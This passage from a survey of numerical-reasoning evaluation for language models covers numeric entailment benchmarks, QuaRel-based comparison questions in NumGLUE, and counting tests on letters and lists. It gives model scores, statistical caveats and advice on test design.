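*Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* used the same idea with tables in 2023, on a much larger scale. The premise might be a table showing that a film cost $137 million and took $245.4 million at the box office. The model judges whether a sentence about the film is true or false. Some changes to the sentence keep the label, as when "two hours" becomes "2 hours". Others flip it, as when the correct profit of $108.4 million becomes $120.9 million.

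Accuracy changed little when a number was rewritten in another notation and the label stayed the same, but it fell sharply when the number also changed and the label flipped. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 went from 77.6% to 77.2% in the first case and from 90.6% to 56.8% in the second. Flan-T5 fell from 88.9% to 17.3% when the label flipped. A model that gave the same answer to both versions of every item would have scores that add up to 100%. Flan-T5's add up to about 106%, so it may have done this for nearly every item. TAPEX, a model built for tables, scored 95.9% on the original arithmetic sentences and 4.3% on the changed ones, as a model would if it almost always answered "true".

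Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on number words rose from 54.1% to 73.4% when the labels flipped, probably because it tended to answer "false", which was now correct more often. A rise after a label flip is no better evidence of numeracy than a fall.

### Training on the task, or adding a calculator

Models trained on the kinds of sentence pair found in EQUATE do much better on some of its sets than on others. *Pre-Calc* (Veerendranath, Shah and Ghate, 2024) reports F1 scores of 99 to 100 on the Stress Test for BERT and RoBERTa after such training. Versions of the same two models scored between 53 and 69 on AwpNLI. The Stress Test is therefore no use for comparing models that have trained on it.

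The researchers then let Flan-T5 write out a calculation, such as 73 − 55, and had a calculator work out the answer and compare it with the hypothesis. Its score on AwpNLI rose from 41.6 to 80.3, but its scores fell from 85.7 to 71.3 on RTE-Quant and from 77.5 to 75.2 on NewsNLI. Q-REAS showed the same trade-off in 2019, with better arithmetic and worse reading. The AwpNLI score may be inflated, since the extra training used collections of word problems that could overlap with the ones behind AwpNLI.

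### Arithmetic and comparison in 49 open models

Mahendra and colleagues wanted pairs that each test a single skill, and more "undecided" cases than EQUATE has. Their benchmark has 5,869 pairs on arithmetic and 10,096 on comparison, in addition to the pairs about notation.

For arithmetic, the researchers corrected AwpNLI and added three other collections of word problems. ChatGPT combined each question with its answer to make a statement, and they checked the results. In the new false pairs, the wrong number can be any positive number, so some are probably easier to reject than AwpNLI's.

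The 971 "undecided" arithmetic pairs come from a collection of word problems that each lack a necessary piece of information. The researchers paired each problem with either the answer to the original, complete version or a wrong answer, and asked whether that answer followed from the problem. This is a good method because the hypothesis looks as plausible as in a solvable pair, and only the gap in the premise makes the pair undecided.

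Most of the comparison pairs (9,120) use "more than" or "less than". The researchers made the true and false pairs by changing a number, adding one of these phrases, or both. They made the "undecided" pairs by swapping the sentences of true pairs. For example, "Rasik walked 20 m" makes "Rasik walked less than 80 m" true, but the second sentence leaves the first undecided. They then varied these pairs by changing numbers and adding "not".

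The other 976 pairs compare two things in the same sentence. Given 6 birds and 3 nests, "there are more birds than nests" is true. Swapping the nouns or changing "more" to "fewer" makes it false, and doing both makes it true again. None of these pairs is undecided.

The table shows the median macro F1 for each kind of model among the 20 in the main results, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

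| Kind of model | Arithmetic | "More than" and "less than" | Comparing two things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on entailment pairs (6 models) | 0.36 (0.33–0.43) | 0.52 (0.48–0.65) | 0.65 (0.59–0.80) |
| General, 7 to 11 billion parameters (7 models) | 0.43 (0.40–0.63) | 0.44 (0.34–0.62) | 0.69 (0.54–0.81) |
| Mathematical, 7 billion parameters (7 models) | 0.37 (0.27–0.45) | 0.37 (0.28–0.48) | 0.47 (0.37–0.73) |

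The small models did best at "more than" and "less than", although they were the oldest. The larger models had a clear lead only in arithmetic, mostly because of one model, Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.63.

Mathematical training seemed to help with the calculations. Qwen2.5-Math was right on 77.4% of the pairs that needed addition and 82.9% of those that needed division, while the small model DeBERTa-v3 was right on 69.0% and 31.1%. Accuracy tended to fall as the numbers got larger, and models had more trouble when the premise contained a number they didn't need. In one example, Sally has 9 orange balloons and 4 blue ones and finds 2 more orange ones, but the question is only about the orange ones.

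Models specialised for mathematics lost most of this advantage on the "undecided" pairs. On the arithmetic pairs, Qwen2.5-Math had higher accuracy than the general version of Qwen2.5 (61.9% against 55.5%) but a lower macro F1 (0.45 against 0.51). It recognised only one of the 971 "undecided" pairs, a recall of 0.001. Llama-3.1-8B recognised about 45. Gemma-2-9B recognised 75% of them, but it overused the label, and about half of its "undecided" answers were wrong.

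Recall was even lower on "more than" and "less than". DeBERTa-v3 had the best recall on "undecided" among the 12 models with detailed results, at 0.35, and several models got none of the 2,452 pairs right. The usual mistake seems to be answering "false" because the numbers differ. The scores of ALBERT, another small model, imply that it called more than half of the undecided pairs false.

A model that never answers "undecided" can still reach 83% accuracy on the arithmetic pairs and 73% on the "more than" and "less than" pairs, so testers should always report recall for each label.

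These results have limits that matter more each year. The largest model had 12 billion parameters. Every large model answered without examples in the prompt or written-out steps, although some of the arithmetic takes two or more operations. The researchers chose the prompt by testing three on one older model, Llama-2, so a different prompt might have drawn more "Maybe" answers from the other models.

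### What stronger models do

Comparing the numbers should no longer be an obstacle. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for almost all of the recent models it covers on sorting numbers and finding the largest or smallest, though the numbers were in one notation, unlike those that caused errors in Yuchi and colleagues' experiment. Models that answered directly were still poor at multiplication and division. Models with extended reasoning did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A test that asks for direct answers to the arithmetic pairs therefore partly measures how well a model calculates without writing out the steps.

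Larger models still had trouble recognising undecided pairs a little after Mahendra and colleagues' tests, though in a subject other than numbers. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on sentences about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Overall accuracy was between 71% and 91%, and most models were right on more than 90% of the false pairs. Llama-3 was right on only 48% of the undecided pairs and called 35% of them false, while Claude 3 did best, with 84.9%.

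This weakness may have faded since 2024. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, agreed with the majority of human annotators on more than 90% of ordinary entailment pairs, most of which were undecided. Those pairs are not about quantities, so the result doesn't show that the same models would handle "less than 80 m" and "less than 20 m" correctly. But it is a good reason not to assume that a 2026 model has the same recall as a 2024 one.

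The closest test of stronger models on numbers uses real claims from fact-checking sites. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, gave models a claim and the evidence for or against it, and asked whether the claim was true or false. They then changed the numbers in the true claims. The models they tested were far stronger than those in Mahendra and colleagues' experiments, though newer models have since overtaken them all.

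Most models detected when a random number of the same length replaced the right one. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rejected 96.7% of these claims and GPT-5 rejected 89.2%. GPT-5 also rejected nearly a quarter of the original true claims, so part of its score comes from a tendency to answer "false". Even so, adding the scores for the original and altered versions suggests that GPT-5 judged both correctly for at least 65% of the claims, and Gemini for at least 79%. These figures are approximate because the original set includes some claims that the researchers did not change. The 2018 GPT's minimum on NewsNLI was 23%.

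The models had more trouble with claims that were true but less exact. If the evidence gives 25%, "between 20 and 30 percent" is true by the range rule. GPT-4o accepted 80.0% of the original claims but only 55.3% of those with a range, and Gemini without extended reasoning fell from 82.7% to 43.9%. GPT-5 and o3, OpenAI models that reason at length, hardly changed. Perhaps the other models were rejecting claims whose numbers did not exactly match the evidence.

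The lowest scores in Aarnes and Setty's tests need more caution. When they replaced the number in a claim with a row of # signs and gave no examples in the prompt, no model answered "false" more than 26% of the time. They counted every "true" as an error, but a claim with its number hidden is usually undecided rather than false, and the models could not give that answer.

Models also scored low when percentages were made negative, so that 4% became −4%. GPT-5, for example, scored 33%. This test had only 51 claims, and some models may have read the minus sign as a dash.

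Testing whether a model recognises missing information requires the third label, "undecided". The range rule makes labelled sentence pairs easy to produce, since a program can choose two ranges, write a sentence for each and work out the label. For each pattern, the program should produce equal numbers of every label the pattern allows. If the premise and hypothesis both use "less than", for example, half the pairs should be labelled true and half undecided, so that a model has to compare the numbers to choose the right label.

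## Comparison questions built from QuaRel

The questions in Task 3 of NumGLUE come from QuaRel, a dataset of short stories that mostly describe quantities with words such as "heavier" and "further". Answering them requires both the text and a rule about the world that the text leaves out, whereas a reader can judge most entailment pairs from the text alone. One question gives the weights of a golf ball (40 g) and a baseball (150 g) and asks which has the higher gravitational force.

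### The original stories

*QuaRel* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018) contains 2,771 story questions with two options each. In one, Alan's toy car goes further on wood than on thick carpet, and the reader has to choose which surface has more resistance. The answer is the carpet, and working it out requires knowing that friction slows things down.

The questions cover 19 properties, including friction, speed, mass, gravity and loudness. *A Generate-Validate Approach to Answering Questions about Qualitative Relationships* (2019) counts 25 relations between pairs of these properties. Some pairs rise together, like mass and gravity, while in others one falls as the other rises, like friction and speed. Roughly half of the questions are about friction.

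Tafjord and colleagues gave each crowdworker one relation in plain English, such as "If a surface has more friction, then an object will travel slower". The worker chose two objects, people or situations to compare and wrote a question about them. The researchers showed the workers many examples but encouraged them to use their own words, and the wording varies a lot. Before collecting the data, the researchers wrote a grammar of 142 rules for friction questions. It couldn't parse 66% of the friction questions the workers wrote.

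Each question also has a logical form, which is a short formal summary. It calls the two situations "worlds". For Alan's car, with the wood floor as world 1 and the carpet as world 2, it amounts to this:

distance higher in world 1 → friction higher in world 2; friction higher in world 1

The part before the arrow is the fact in the story, and the two parts after it are the claims in options A and B. A small program contains the rule that distance falls as friction rises. The car went further in world 1, so friction must be higher in world 2, and the program picks A.

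The workers never saw this notation. Three of them answered five simple follow-up questions about each story, such as which property the options ask about and whether it is higher or lower in the right answer. The researchers worked out the logical form from their replies.

One person got 96.4% of the development questions right. On the test questions, a program that searched a large collection of text for each option scored 48.6%, and Tafjord and colleagues' best model scored 68.7%. An earlier version of that model made about 70% of its errors by mixing up the two situations being compared.

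### Replacing the words with numbers

NumGLUE's annotators picked the QuaRel questions whose quantities can be compared as numbers and replaced the descriptions with figures. Mishra, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Question Format Independent Numerical Reasoning*, which describes an early version of the suite, give these examples:

| In QuaRel | With numbers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
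| A golf ball has a smaller mass than a baseball. Which has the weaker gravitational field? | Golf ball 78 g, baseball 0.159 kg | Golf ball in both |
| The greyhound is slim and the rottweiler is heavy. Which gets faster more quickly? | Greyhound 88 lb, rottweiler 79 lb | Changes from greyhound to rottweiler |
| The checkout is faster at the big store than at the small one. Which store is quicker? | Big store 5 minutes, small store 20 minutes | Big store in both |

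The result was 807 questions, with 564 for training, 81 for development and 162 for testing. They may come from fewer than 807 stories, because the dog question also appears in Mishra and colleagues' released data with weights of 40 kg and 35 kg.

In the version with a 40 g golf ball and a 150 g baseball, the reader needs the rule that gravitational force increases with mass, and must also compare 150 with 40 to find that the baseball is heavier and so has the higher force. QuaRel's wording already gives the result of that comparison ("a smaller mass"), so the original question tests only the rule. Mishra and colleagues describe the comparison as a subtraction, but the reader can answer without calculating the 110 g difference. The version with 78 g and 0.159 kg is harder because it also requires a unit conversion.

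Tafjord and colleagues said that their models did not handle values such as "10 mph" well, because whether 10 mph is low or high depends on the context. Task 3 avoids this problem by giving two values to compare. This makes the questions easier to write and mark, but a model can answer them without knowing whether 40 g is heavy or light for a ball.

### Two options or a premise and a hypothesis

Chen and colleagues reused Task 3, with the same split, as the "quantitative question answering" part of Quantitative 101. They left out NumGLUE's other new tasks because these also require skills such as writing equations.

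The premise–hypothesis pairs in the suite's "quantitative natural language inference" part come from EQUATE, the collection by Ravichander and colleagues, not from QuaRel, though the two parts are easy to confuse. NumGLUE also contains both kinds, as Task 3 and Task 7, so an overall score from either suite doesn't show how a model did on comparison questions.

A tester could turn the golf ball question into entailment pairs:

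| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The golf ball weighs 40 g and the baseball 150 g | The baseball has the higher gravitational force | True |
| The golf ball weighs 40 g and the baseball 150 g | The golf ball has the higher gravitational force | False |
| The golf ball weighs 40 g and the baseball more than 30 g | The baseball has the higher gravitational force | Undecided |

The main gain is the "undecided" label. The model also has to judge each claim by itself instead of picking the better of two.

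The drawback is that many of QuaRel's rules hold only if everything else is equal. If a two-option question compares a 40 kg greyhound with a 35 kg rottweiler, the expected answer is that the rottweiler speeds up faster, because lighter things speed up more easily. But the weights alone don't prove this, since the greyhound may have stronger legs. A careful annotator would label that pair "undecided", and the question would no longer test the rule. Adding "can't tell" as a third option, along with some questions for which it is right, would bring most of the benefit without this problem, as long as the instructions tell the model to assume everything else is equal.

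### Scores against chance

With two options, guessing gets about 50%.

| Model | Score on Task 3 (F1) |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 50.0 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 11 |
| GPT-3, with examples from Task 3 | 46 |
| 16 variants of BERT, LinkBERT and RoBERTa (Chen and colleagues, 2023) | 50.4–54.3 |
| 12 variants of BERT and RoBERTa (Veerendranath and colleagues, 2024) | 51.2–61.1 |
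| GPT-3 13B, trained on all eight NumGLUE tasks | 71.2 |
| Humans | 97.8 |

A model that always picked one of the options would get about half the questions right, so GPT-3, with a score of 11, must usually have given some other kind of answer. Its score doesn't mean that it compared numbers badly.

The test set is too small for most of the other differences to mean much. The 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is about

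1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 162 questions and a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, the 95% margin of error is 7.7 points, so a model that guesses could easily score from 42% to 58%. All 16 variants in Chen and colleagues' experiments fall in that range, as do ten of the twelve that Veerendranath and colleagues tested. GPT-3 13B scores clearly above it.

The margin is wider for the difference between two models' scores, at about 11 points if their errors are independent. Veerendranath and colleagues trained models to pick out the numbers and the operation in word problems. RoBERTa's score rose from 52.3 to 61.1, and BERT's fell from 56.8 to 53.9. They concluded that the training improved commonsense reasoning, but both changes are within the margin. BERT without this training had scored 53.2 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, 3.6 points below the 56.8 reported here, so repeating an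 experiment can change a score by more than the 2.9 points BERT lost.

The true margins are probably wider, because many of the questions are alike. Mishra and colleagues measured sentence similarity within each dataset and found that most QuaRel questions closely resembled others in the set. NumGLUE's new tasks were less repetitive, although Task 3 accounted for some of the remaining repetition. Five of six Task 3 questions in a preview of the released data are about distance travelled, and three of those use the same rule (at equal speed, whoever travels for longer goes further).

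A model that doesn't know a rule may get every question about it wrong. If the 162 test questions came in groups of three that a model always got right or wrong together, there would be only 54 independent results, and the margin of error would be 13 points instead of 7.7. Mishra and colleagues kept very similar questions in the same part of the split. This keeps near copies of test questions out of the training data, but it can leave several near copies of the same question in the test set.

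All of these models are old. *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (2023) reported that large language models did significantly better on the original QuaRel questions when a logic program applied the rules for them. Current models are much stronger and compare numbers written in the same notation almost perfectly, so they would probably come close to the human score of 97.8 on Task 3. The test could then hardly separate them, since the difference between 95% and 98% is about five questions. There are only 162 questions, so a tester who needs a figure for a particular model should run them all instead of relying on published scores.

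### Right answers that don't need the quantities

A model can often get a Task 3 question right without understanding the quantities in it. The table shows how two shortcuts would do on seven of the published questions. One uses only the cue word, choosing the larger number for words like "further" and the smaller for words like "weaker". The other ignores the numbers and relies on common knowledge about the objects.

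| Question | Right answer | Cue word only | Common knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball 40 g, baseball 150 g: higher gravitational force? | Baseball | Right | Right |
| Golf ball 78 g, baseball 0.159 kg: weaker gravitational field? | Golf ball | Wrong | Right |
| Greyhound 40 kg, rottweiler 35 kg: gets faster more quickly? | Rottweiler | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cat runs for 1 minute, dog for 65 seconds, same speed: greater distance? | Dog | Right | No help |
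| Race car drives for 45 minutes, pickup for 35, same speed: greater distance? | Race car | Right | Probably right |
| Ball rolls 6 m on asphalt, 4 m on gravel: smoother road? | Asphalt | Right | Right |
| Marble meets 5 N of resistance on dirt, 17 N on sand: travels further? | Dirt | Wrong | Probably right |

A model that combined the cue word with the right rule would get six of the seven questions right by comparing the numerals without their units. For example, it would choose 5 over 17 because "further" calls for the smaller resistance. It would fail only on the golf ball question with mixed units, because 0.159 is less than 78. The question about the cat and the dog also mixes units, but 65 is greater than 1, so comparing the numerals still gives the right answer. A better version would have the cat run for 1 minute and the dog for 50 seconds.

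The rewriting sometimes left other clues in the text. In the shopping question, a customer can get through the big store's checkout "in 5 minutes whereas it can take 20" at the small one. The words "whereas it can take" already suggest that the small store is slower.

Mishra and colleagues checked for such clues by training a model on only part of each item. It scored 25.1 on Task 3 when given only the question and 22.8 when given only the story. They took low scores like these as evidence that NumGLUE has little bias, but random guessing between the options would score about 50, so the model can't have been reliably choosing between them. In their 2020 results, the version given only the story got no answer exactly right, so its 22.8 must have come from partial credit for overlapping words. A more useful check would hide only the numbers, keep the options, and test whether the model scores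 well above 50.

To find out why a model fails, a tester can ask each question in three ways. The first, QuaRel's original wording, tests only the rule. The second uses numbers and states the rule in the prompt, so it tests mainly the comparison. The third uses numbers without stating the rule, so it tests both. *QuaRTz* (2019), an open-domain successor to QuaRel, is a good template for the second version because each of its 3,864 two-option questions comes with a sentence that gives the general rule. A model that passes the first two versions but fails the third probably has trouble recalling the rule and applying it to numbers at the same time.

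## Counting

Researchers use the word "counting" for at least four tasks. A model may have to count the letters in a word, the items in a list, or the events or people in a passage, such as how many people got shells from Joan. It may also have to recall a count that the text doesn't give, such as how many legs a bird has. These tasks depend on different abilities, so a single score for "counting" is hard to interpret.

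### Letters in a word

The best-known counting question is how many r's there are in "strawberry". The usual explanation for wrong answers is that a model receives a word as tokens, not letters. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between 4 and 9 tokens, depending on the model. A token doesn't show which letters it contains, so the model has to have learned them.

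*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested whether models miscount letters because tokens hide them. Its set of questions about counting or locating letters was about a hundred times larger than earlier sets. In the counting questions, how a word split into tokens was only weakly related to whether the model was right. The word's length and the true count mattered more. Long tokens did hurt when the model had to say where in the word a letter was. Tokens do hide letters, then, but they are probably not the main reason for wrong counts.

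*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing when counting letters in words. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. If three counts are equally common, both patterns score about 33%. Most letters in ordinary words occur only once, so a test made from random words would give a high score to a model that always answers "1". Testers should therefore include equal numbers of each count.

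Those models date from 2024, so their results are no guide to current frontier models. Even then, splitting words into single letters and having the model write out its steps raised accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98%, according to *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025). The Number Cookbook benchmark includes much the same task, counting the digits in a long numeral.

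### Events and people in a passage

Mishra and colleagues made two of NumGLUE's tasks from DROP, dividing the questions by type of answer. Task 5 has questions answered with a number, such as "How many counties were added in 1887?" (2). Task 6 has questions that need a comparison but are answered with a name or phrase, such as "Which player kicked the shortest field goal?" (David Akers). The researchers removed questions that had no answer or closely resembled others, and they corrected answers such as "7.0 students". Three annotators then checked each test question, and the researchers removed the few that were invalid or that the annotators disagreed about.

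Neither task is a pure counting test. Task 6 is about comparison, and Task 5 mixes counting with other arithmetic. A question asking how many yards longer one field goal was than another would belong in Task 5, but answering it takes subtraction. To get a counting test, a tester has to select the questions whose answer is the number of separate things the passage mentions, and drop any where the passage states that number.

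The F1 score gives partial credit for text answers but not for single numbers. A model that answers "David" instead of "David Akers" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. If the correct answer is 12, a model scores 0 whether it answers 11 or 100.

For counting questions, always giving their most common answer is a fairer baseline than guessing at random. Mishra and colleagues' random baseline for questions with numeric answers picks a number between 0 and 100, which would be right about 1% of the time. A short passage rarely mentions dozens of separate events, so a model that always answered "2" would probably do far better.

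### Remembered counts

NumerSense, a 2020 dataset, tests a model's memory for numbers by having it fill a gap in a sentence with a number from a small range. *Numerical Correlation in Text* (Spokoyny, Wu and Xiong, 2022) quotes one of these sentences, about how many feet tall some plant varieties can grow.

Many sentences with a missing number don't contain enough information to determine it. Birds have two legs, but some plants grow to 6 feet and others to 10. If the scorer accepts only the number in the original sentence, a model can lose points for sensible answers. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping only the sentences that several people, working separately, complete with the same number.

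NumGLUE's Task 1 avoids most of this ambiguity. Each annotator wrote down a fact, such as that a day has 24 hours, and then a question that depends on a fact like this, such as "How many faces do 10 dice have?" (60). A model may get this wrong because it doesn't know that a die has six faces or because it multiplies badly, so the tester should also ask for the fact by itself. Either way, the model is remembering and calculating, not counting.

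### Items in a list

List counting is the easiest kind of counting to test, because a program can generate any number of lists with known answers. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. For each length, they made 20 lists in each of five styles: common English words, rare words, words from one other language, words in mixed scripts, and random strings.

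On common words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2-32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5-72B. Accuracy did not fall smoothly as the lists got longer. Qwen 2.5-32B got every list of 10 right but only 5% of the lists of 11, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number. Three other models did the same, while Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were almost always too low. Every model did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens, so the number of tokens can't be what made the word lists hard.

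Newer models can mostly handle short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 scored 78% with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion on lists of up to 20 items.

Longer lists are still difficult. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) introduces a benchmark called WhatCounts to test whether the kind of item matters. Its lists contain addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols, with no repeats and a vertical bar between items. Only exact answers count as correct. The paper gives three ranges of length (7–17, 85–115 and 550–650) but refers to four. Its published figures fit 20 lists in each of four ranges, or 80 lists for each kind of item.

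The gap between each model's accuracy on its best and worst kinds of item was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The figure of "over 40%" therefore describes only o3. With 80 lists of each kind, a model that counted all six kinds equally well could still show an average gap of up to about 14 points by chance. The gap for o3 is too large to be explained that way, and Claude's probably is too, but the other two may be noise.

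More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of 10. Three of the four models were much better at putting a tag around each item than at counting the items, so they could usually tell where one item ended and the next began.

### How far current models can count

In the broadest recent comparison, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many a's there were. It asked each model once at each length, starting from 1, and allowed no tools. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length that best divides its results, so that the model is right more than half the time up to that length and less than half the time beyond it.

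The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Accuracy drops abruptly near the limit. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was right at least 80% of the time at about 313 items but no more than 20% of the time at 345.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
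| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. The list ends with models from around August 2026, so newer ones may do better. But results do not improve steadily from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 reached about 158, a quarter of Opus 4.6's result.

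Small differences in these figures mean little, because rescanning the same model can change its figure by 20% to 30%. Scores also depend on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the a's but only to 19 with section signs (§). But when Dai and Fan tried eleven such variations on 16 models, the models stayed in roughly the same order.

Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and the last digit was usually correct. The model seems to have kept track of most of the count but dropped a whole hundred.

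### Why counting is hard for these models

Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token collects information from other tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average and so doesn't preserve totals. The sequences 10 and 1100 are both half ones, and *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that attention without information about position gives them the same representation. Real models have information about position, which removes this obstacle.

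Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, describe two ways a transformer could count how often a token occurs. One is to keep a separate tally for every token in its vocabulary, but this requires at least as many internal dimensions as there are tokens, and large models have many times more tokens than dimensions.

Alternatively, the token could attend only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the model has to turn 1/c back into c. This gets harder as c grows. Going from 2 copies to 3 changes the weight from 0.5 to 0.33, but going from 100 to 101 changes it only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part of the network that does this conversion has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A model of fixed size will therefore lack the precision to count correctly beyond some length,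 which the proof doesn't specify.

A model could also add one item at a time as the text passes through its layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) argues that a model with N layers can do at most N such steps. GPT-5.4 counts past 200 with reasoning off and probably has fewer than 200 layers, so it is unlikely to count this way.

How often numbers appear in training text may matter too. Small and round numbers are common, so a model might default to them when it fails to count correctly. That would explain both the "1" answers about letters and the multiples of 10 for long lists. But the direct evidence is weak. Ait Hou and colleagues counted how often each number occurred in 50,000 documents of OLMo's training mix and found no explanation there for the model's most common wrong answers.

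Several experiments suggest that a model may hold the right count internally and still give a wrong answer. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the count from the model's internal state. When the models answered wrongly, the probe still gave the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe fitted to shuffled counts. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) calls this a "routing failure", meaning that the count doesn't reach the output. Yuchi and colleagues found something similar when small models compared numbers.

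This can't be the whole explanation for long lists. The probe in Ait Hou and colleagues' experiment worked only on lengths from 3 to 15, the range used to fit it. Dai and Fan examined six open models beyond their counting limits, and none of their probes could recover the exact count. The early layers still contained a rough signal that rose with the length, but the later layers didn't turn it into an answer. Models seem to fail on short lists mainly because they don't output the count they hold internally, and on long lists because that internal count is no longer exact.

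Dai and Fan also found that some models keep the count in the internal states of the most recent items. When they copied the states of the last eight to twelve items from one sequence into another, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, continued counting from the first sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases.

### Writing the items out, or running code

In theory, writing out steps should help a model count. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that a model that writes down each step can update a running total indefinitely, because the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

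Dai and Fan found less encouraging results when they compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, gained a lot of capacity, and others lost some.

Their explanation is that identical items give the model no way to keep its place. If it writes "37" beside an "a", nothing in the original sequence shows which "a" it had reached. The same models could carry a running total through hundreds of written instructions, where each step is different. In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the final number also did not follow from the visible steps. Another model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct.

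Ordinary lists have distinct items, so a model can number them as it goes, which ought to work better. The evidence so far is mixed. Raising o3's reasoning effort on the WhatCounts lists hardly changed its accuracy. When Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, to count step by step, it lost its place and added items that weren't there. With a numbered list, the tester can at least see where the count went wrong.

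Code doesn't remove the problem either if the model has to type the list into the program. Ríos-García and colleagues gave three of their models a Python tool. Accuracy rose, but so did the gap between the best and worst kinds of item. Copying errors may be part of the reason. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items into a tool call, and both copied perfectly up to lengths of more than 400 items. On longer sequences, one left out blocks of items and the other repeated some. A program that correctly counts a faulty copy can still give the wrong answer. This doesn't happen if the program reads the original list from a file, but then the test measures whether the model can write a line of code.

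### A test with 200 lists

Testing a model's counting only on lists whose lengths are multiples of 5 is a bad plan, because the model can score well by rounding. Suppose a test has 200 ordinary lists, ten at each of the lengths 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. A model that rounded every count to the nearest 5 would get full marks, and one that rounded to the nearest 10 would get half.

It is better to use every length from 5 to 100 twice, and the lengths from 5 to 12 a third time. This gives 40 lists in each of five bands: 5–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100. Each band can have ten lists of common words, ten of people's names, ten of cities and ten of chemical names, with no repeats within a list. A vertical bar is a safer separator than a comma, because chemical names often contain commas. The prompt asks for a single integer. A reply without one counts as wrong, and the tester reports the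 number of such replies separately.

An evaluation should score each list on whether the answer is exact and on the size of the error, which is the difference between the answer and the true length. The table shows how three imaginary models would score.

| | Rounds to the nearest 10 | Always one too low | Exact up to 50, then always "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | 10.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Exact answers, lengths ending in 0 | 100% | 0% | 52% |
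| Exact answers, other lengths | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average error (items) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| Wrong answers that are multiples of 10 | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

Neither accuracy nor average error is enough by itself. The model whose count is always one too low has the worst accuracy and the smallest average error. It may be counting the separators, since a list of 20 items has only 19. The model that stops at 50 has by far the best accuracy, but its average error is about five times that of the model that rounds.

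Rounding shows up most clearly in the second and third rows. A model that counts each item should do about as well on lists of 60 as on lists of 59 or 61. Another sign is the share of wrong answers that are multiples of 10, which should be about a tenth if the errors are spread evenly and much higher if the model is guessing round numbers.

Models usually count short lists exactly and round the counts of long ones, so the tester should report every score by length band. With 40 lists in a band, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not to rank two similar models.

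For the strongest models, 100 items may be too few. If a model gets nearly everything right, the tester can keep the same design and increase the lengths to several hundred, with only about a tenth of them ending in 0.

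## Numeral categorisation: saying what kind of number it is

In numeral categorisation, the number is already in the text and the model only has to name its role, whereas in a counting test the model has to produce the number. Most of the datasets come from finance, where a short message can contain many numbers with different meanings.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Numeral Understanding in Financial Tweets for Fine-grained Crowd-based Forecasting*, give the example of an investor's post about Tesla, which has nine numerals in about 25 words:

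| In the post | What the numerals stand for | Category | Finer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Tesla's share price | Monetary | Quote |
| 50 & 200- DMA | Lengths of two moving averages, in days | Indicator | None |
| (197-230) | Values of those averages | Monetary | Quote |
| res (274-279) | Range where the writer expects a rise to stall | Monetary | Support or resistance |
| obj: 310 | Price the writer expects soon | Monetary | Forecast |
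| Stop loss:239 | Price at which the writer will sell to limit a loss | Monetary | Stop loss |
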